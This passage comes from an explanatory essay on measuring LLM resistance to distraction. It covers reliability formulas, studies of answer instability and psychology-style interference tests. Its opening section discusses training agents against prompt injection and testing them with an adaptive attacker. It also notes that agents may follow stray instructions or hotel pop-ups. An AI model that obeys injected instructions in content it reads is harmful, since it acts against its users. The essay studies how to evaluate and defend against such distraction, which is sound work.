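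| What the model learned | Effect of harmless training on injections | Effect of injection training on irrelevant facts | Response to genuine warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep to what the task needs | Fewer succeed | Less distraction | May ignore more of them |
| To check who is speaking | Fewer succeed if the harmless set included stray instructions | Little change | Unchanged if it trusts the browser |
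| To recognise the training examples | Little change | Little change | May ignore those that look like the examples |

The harmless test should score stray instructions separately. The remark about Friday is meant harmlessly but phrased as a command. If injection training helped only with remarks like this, the model would have learned to be careful with instructions, and the paragraph about Rome would distract it as much as before.

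The injection test should include an attacker who can adapt to each trained copy and gets the same number of attempts against each. As in the pop-up experiment, detecting a small difference would take hundreds of trials per copy. The experimenters should repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

If the trained copies ignored more warnings, the next step would be to add genuine warnings to the training data and reward the model for responding to them. A model that ignored everything outside the task would then no longer earn the full reward.

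## Is resistance to distraction a separate, measurable capability?

A developer whose booking agent keeps clicking hotel pop-ups could train it to resist distraction or wait for a more capable model. Waiting makes sense only if resistance improves with general ability. DistractionIF suggests that resistance may not improve this way, since larger Qwen3 models followed more stray instructions than smaller ones, but one benchmark can't establish that resistance is a separate capability.

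If resistance to distraction is a separate capability, scores on different tests of it should correlate. For example, a model that is unusually good at ignoring pop-ups should also tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant sentences. The scores should also predict failures that general ability does not predict. Checking either requires reliable scores, meaning that repeating a test would rank the models in about the same order.

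### The weakness of paired measurement

Most good tests of distraction give a model the same items with and without a distractor and measure how much the distractor lowers its score. Using the same items keeps their difficulty from being mistaken for distraction. If an agent can't read an airline's fare table, it fails both versions, so that failure doesn't affect the difference between the scores.

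Unfortunately, the subtraction also cancels most of what distinguishes one model from another, because strong models tend to do well on both versions and weak models badly on both. Random errors don't cancel, because the errors on one version are unrelated to those on the other.

Suppose each of the two scores has a variance of 100 across models, of which 10 is noise (a reliability of 0.9), and the scores correlate at 0.8. The difference between them then has a variance of 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40, of which 10 + 10 = 20 is noise, so half of the apparent variation in how much distraction lowers a model's score is noise.

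For two scores with equal variances, the general formula is

*r*(difference) = (*r*xx + *r*yy − 2*r*xy) / (2 − 2*r*xy)

where *r*xx and *r*yy are the reliabilities of the two scores and *r*xy is the correlation between them. In the example, this gives (0.9 + 0.9 − 1.6) / (2 − 1.6) = 0.5. If the scores correlated at 0.85 instead, the reliability would fall to 0.33.

Unreliable scores also make tests look less correlated than they are. The expected correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two tests of the same capability would therefore correlate at 0.5 if each had a reliability of 0.5.

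According to the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the number of items in a test raises its reliability from *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a reliability of 0.5 would rise to 0.67, and to 0.8 with a second doubling. Longer tests are easier to give to models than to people, because a model can start every item afresh and doesn't get tired.

The drop in accuracy under distraction also depends on where a model starts, a problem that longer tests do not fix. A model that falls from 80% to 60% loses 20 points, while one that falls from 10% to 5% loses only 5 points but half of its correct answers. One remedy is to compare log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. These fall by 0.98 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, so the two losses look much more alike.

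### Damage that the average hides

A distraction can have large effects on individual questions even when its average effect is near zero. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice with each of ten passages.

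For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the accuracy with the nonsense minus the accuracy without it. Instability is the average size of the change, whether it helps or hurts:

*INS* = (1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Here is an invented example with ten questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
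| Accuracy without (%) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy with (%) | 40 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Change (points) | −60 | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 | +30 | +50 |

Average accuracy falls only from 66% to 65%. But the changes add up to 190 points if we ignore their signs, so instability is 19 points. The worst tenth is just question 1, so worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

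Real models show the same pattern. On the four benchmarks, gpt-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but its accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points on the worst tenth of questions. The table gives results for five of the eight models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Accuracy without | Average change | Instability | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
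| gpt-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

A model will do worse on some questions by chance, even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance loss by comparing answers to the unaltered questions with one another, and subtracted it from the results. For gpt-5.5 on GPQA, the uncorrected loss was 28.9 points, of which chance accounted for 16.8.

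They also picked the worst tenth using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. The loss was 15.6 points, with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 24.4, so it is evidently real but its size is uncertain.

Made-up words contain no instructions and don't suggest a rival answer, so this test measures general sensitivity to context more than capture by a particular item. Web pages also made gpt-5.4 unstable, and earlier questions and answers made it the most unstable.

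### Which questions and which models

The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Of the questions in either model's worst tenth, 9% were in both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Noise doesn't explain the low correlation between models' changes. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers in half, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average. If two models' changes truly correlated at 0.30, the observed correlation would still have been at least 0.22.

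This makes it difficult to build a short test of resistance, because one model's failure on a question is almost no help in predicting whether another model will fail it. In an ordinary exam, a few well-chosen questions can rank the candidates because some questions are harder for nearly everyone. A benchmark made from one model's failures would also be biased against that model.

Changing the amount of nonsense also changes which questions it affects. The changes caused by 10 and 100 tokens of nonsense correlated at more than 0.5 in both models, but those caused by 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08 in gpt-5.4 and 0.24 in gpt-5.5. Even ten tokens had some effect. The loss on the worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for gpt-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for gpt-5.5.

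The results are more encouraging for whole models than for single questions. The eight models rank similarly by instability on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions), with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.86. So instability seems to depend partly on the model, not only on the subject.

Accuracy and stability are only weakly correlated on MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation of about 0.17, so resistance to distraction isn't simply the reverse of ability either. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite was the most accurate of the eight models but the second least stable, while gpt-oss-120b was sixth in accuracy and second in stability. Training can also raise accuracy while lowering stability. In a related test of smaller models, the assistant version of gemma-4-12B was 20 points more accurate than the base model, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base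 model.

This is the best evidence here for a separate capability, but it covers only eight models, and their accuracies were fairly close together. The settings also differed, since two models had to reason a little before answering, and reasoning makes a large difference. Low reasoning effort sharply reduced gpt-5.4's instability and brought it close to gpt-5.5. When gpt-4.1 reasoned step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. Going from medium to high effort brought no further reduction for gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. A resistance score therefore has to specify the reasoning setting as well as the model.

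### Stroop and flanker tests for models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 psychological tasks to text, including the Stroop and flanker tasks, and gave them to 54 open-weight models. They compared the results with existing data from people.

In the Stroop task, models have to name a colour label and ignore a colour word. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% when the label and word agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, models answered with the misleading word 37.6% of the time and people 4.2%.

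Most of this gap disappears in larger models. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, the conflict lowered performance by only 4.3 points more than it did in people, compared with 32 points more across all 54 models. The 95% interval for the nine runs from −3.1 to 14.2, so they may not differ from people on this measure. These larger models gave the misleading word 8.9 points more often than people did. Resistance to distraction looks like a skill that comes with general ability, although a statistical analysis of all the sizes together showed no reliable trend in the performance drop.

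The flanker task shows how low ability can hide distraction, because a model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose. Across all the models, the drop in accuracy from conflict was not reliably larger than in people. But among the 18 models that scored above chance without conflict, the drop was 31.9 points larger than in people.

A large drop in accuracy can also have a cause unrelated to distraction. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six older models strings such as "BBCBB" and asked them to respond only to the middle letter. The models were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response and only 40–60% accurate when they didn't. They may have failed to ignore the outer letters or had trouble finding the middle one. For this reason, de Langis and colleagues recommend looking for agreement between different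 tasks. They also used 30 versions of each prompt.

### Do tests of control belong together?

Hou and colleagues also tested whether their tasks form the groups that psychologists would expect. The "cognitive control" group contained Stroop, flanker and a go/no-go task, in which the model must sometimes withhold a response. The other groups were working memory, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition.

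If the groups reflect real capabilities, a model's score on flanker should help predict its score on Stroop, beyond what its overall performance predicts. The researchers left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task, first using only a general component of the scores on the other 12 tasks, then adding the average score on the remaining tasks in the same group.

Adding the group average reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. Of the 600,600 possible ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% did at least as well. Simulations suggest that the comparison would usually have detected groups as distinct as those in people. In 97 of 100 simulated data sets, no more than 5% of the random groupings did at least as well as the real one.

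This counts against a general capability for cognitive control, but it isn't a direct test of resistance to distraction. The Stroop and flanker scores in this analysis averaged the trials with and without conflict, so a model could score well just by being good at the easy trials. Hou and colleagues averaged them partly because difference scores tend to be unreliable. In a second analysis, they used the main measure from each of 12 tasks, including how much conflict worsened performance in Stroop and flanker. The groups again gave no reliable improvement.

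Another benchmark suggests that the effect of extra demands on accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) changed only how each problem was presented. When five models also had to remember a three-word sequence, their average accuracy changed by +0.2 points on mathematics problems, −1.3 on chains of facts and −6.5 on analogies.

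Distractors that closely resembled the target problem lowered accuracy on analogies and mathematics but not on chains of facts, where the names in the question identify the right chain. The models' starting accuracy was 97% on the chains and 45% on the analogies, so this difference in difficulty could explain part of the contrast.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Any separate capability has to be distinguishable from a very strong general one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. We can therefore predict a model's scores on most of these benchmarks fairly well from its scores on a few.

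The factor may mostly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses appears to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that represents size separately removed this factor and fitted the data better. In CogBattery, too, the main component of the scores correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Scores on two tests of resistance could therefore correlate just because larger models do better on both.

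But the 75% figure doesn't show that resistance to distraction is part of general ability. The ten benchmarks were standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical skills. None of them isolated resistance to distraction, so factor analysis could not have identified it as a separate capability even if it is one.

Haznitrama and colleagues give an example of how a more specific test can add information. They tested models on a visual version of Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles. The scores were almost unrelated to average performance on 11 general benchmarks (correlation 0.09) but strongly related to scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns (0.87). The second correlation comes from only six models, so it is more an illustration than a finding. A test of resistance to distraction would need to show the same pattern across many more models.

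### Why one study dropped attention

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to measure attention from existing benchmarks but had to give up on it. They wanted to infer the strengths of AI systems from the kinds of questions the systems get right, and began with 18 capabilities, including "Attention and Inhibitory Control". GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions required each capability, on a scale from 0 to 5.

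The raters barely agreed about attention. The rank correlation between their ratings was at most 0.09, compared with 0.38 to 0.81 for the 16 capabilities the researchers kept. They dropped attention, along with prospective memory (remembering to do something later).

The disagreement shows that these two raters couldn't identify the demand for attention in these questions, not that models lack this capability. Most benchmark questions probably contain little irrelevant material, so the raters would have had few clear differences to agree on. Paired tests avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which version contains the distractor, so nobody has to judge afterwards how distracting a question was. Someone still has to decide that the added material is irrelevant.

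### Attention in Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues nevertheless list attention as one of ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. They define it as the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular parts of perceptions, thoughts or task demands. They put inhibition under a different faculty, executive functions, together with planning and cognitive flexibility.

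Resisting a pop-up could be classed as either attention or inhibition. An agent might click the orange button because it failed to concentrate on the timetable, or it might concentrate on the timetable and still fail to hold back the click. These would count as weaknesses in different faculties, and a benchmark that records only the click can't distinguish them.

Burnell and colleagues drew the ten faculties from research on people, not from patterns in the scores of AI systems, and present them as a hypothesis and a starting point. They propose measuring each faculty with tasks that target only that ability, using private questions that models can't have trained on. A representative sample of adults would do the same tasks, and each system's score would be its position among the human scores.

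They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent that follows a pop-up in normal use might ignore it when told that the page contains advertisements. Such an agent can resist distraction but doesn't do so by default, and the default is what matters to a traveller who ends up with the wrong booking.

Alongside the framework, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest in March 2026 to build the missing tests. The contest, on the data-science platform Kaggle, offered $200,000 in prizes for evaluations of five faculties, including attention and executive functions. An entrant writing on Astana Hub describes a benchmark of "attention control", which tests whether a model can ignore distractors without losing track of its main instruction. If models score differently on such a benchmark, researchers still need to compare the results with other tests to establish that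 the difference is in attention.

### The same problem in people

Psychologists have had similar trouble showing that people have a general ability to inhibit distraction. Friedman and Miyake (2004) gave people several tests of inhibition and found that scores on the individual tests correlated only weakly. When they modelled what the tests had in common, resistance to distractors was closely related to the ability to stop a habitual response. Neither was related to resisting interference from previously learned material.

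Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) tested younger and older adults on 11 inhibition tasks, including versions of Stroop and flanker. Scores on different tasks again correlated only weakly, although each task was fairly reliable by itself. A model with two kinds of inhibition fitted the data best but explained little of the variation. Rey-Mermet and colleagues questioned whether inhibition is a measurable trait.

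Reliability is often a problem too. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018), in *The Reliability Paradox*, had people do seven classic tasks twice, three weeks apart. Most of the measures were not very reliable, even though the tasks produce some of the best-established effects in psychology. For example, nearly everyone is slower by a similar amount when a word conflicts with its ink colour, so the effect is easy to reproduce but poor at distinguishing one person from another.

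Models may be easier to rank than healthy adults because they differ far more from each other. But much of that variation comes from general ability. In CogBattery, accuracy on Stroop and on a digit-memory test correlated at 0.44 across models, compared with 0.06 in a similar group of people. The main difficulty with models is to show that the variation shared between tests isn't just general ability, whereas with people it is to find any shared variation at all.

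### How to test for a separate capability

A convincing test would need several kinds of distractor, each in more than one task. For example, it could use irrelevant facts in mathematics and reading questions, bright pop-ups on shopping and travel sites, and stray instructions in emails and reports. Every item would come in three versions: one with nothing added, one with the distractor, and one with neutral filler of the same length. The filler is necessary because even nonsense can change a model's answers.

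A test would need many items to measure how much a distractor lowers each model's accuracy. Suppose models average 80% without a distractor and 70% with one, and the true drop in accuracy varies across models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the chance errors in the two versions are independent, the measured drop would have a reliability of about 0.40 with 100 items, 0.77 with 500, and 0.93 with 2,000.

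The experimenters should measure general ability on separate questions without distractors. If they used the same undistracted score to measure ability and to calculate distraction cost, a lucky result would raise both estimates, and this noise would create a correlation between them.

They could then ask whether two tests of resistance still agree among models of equal ability. If the tests correlate at *r*₁₂ with each other, and at *r*₁ and *r*₂ with general ability, the remaining correlation is

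*r*(remaining) = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

Suppose the tests correlate at 0.5. If each also correlates at 0.7 with general ability, the correlation between them after controlling for general ability is 0.02, so general ability explains nearly all of the agreement. If each correlates at only 0.3 with general ability, the remaining correlation is 0.45.

Two tests might agree only because they share a format or a style of prompt, so their scores should also predict mistakes in realistic work, such as wrong bookings on websites not used in the tests. As in CogBattery, the predictions should be for model families left out of the analysis, and the experimenters should compare their grouping of the tests with random groupings.

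| Do the resistance tests agree among models of equal ability? | Do they predict new mistakes better than ability alone? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, for all kinds of distractor | Resistance is a separate capability |
| Yes | No | The tests share something, but it may only be their format |
| No | Yes, each for its own kind of distractor | There are several separate kinds of resistance |
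| No | No | There is no sign of a separate capability |

The last row would count as a refutation only if the scores were reliable. Otherwise, noise might explain why the tests didn't agree.

The third row would also help decide between the accounts of distraction. If mistakes about who is speaking cause one kind of distraction, models that resist stray instructions in emails should also resist them in reports, whether or not they ignore pop-ups. If salience causes another kind, resistance to bright pop-ups on shopping sites should carry over to travel sites but not to inconspicuous remarks in a document.

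Each model would also need a second score, such as the inattentional gap, for genuine warnings. The experimenters should keep the reasoning effort fixed and repeat part of the test with a notice that some of the material may be irrelevant. A model that improves greatly with the notice can resist distraction but doesn't do so by default.

The hardest requirement to meet may be the number of models. Detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 30 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. These figures assume the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Even CogBattery's 54 models came from only 23 families.
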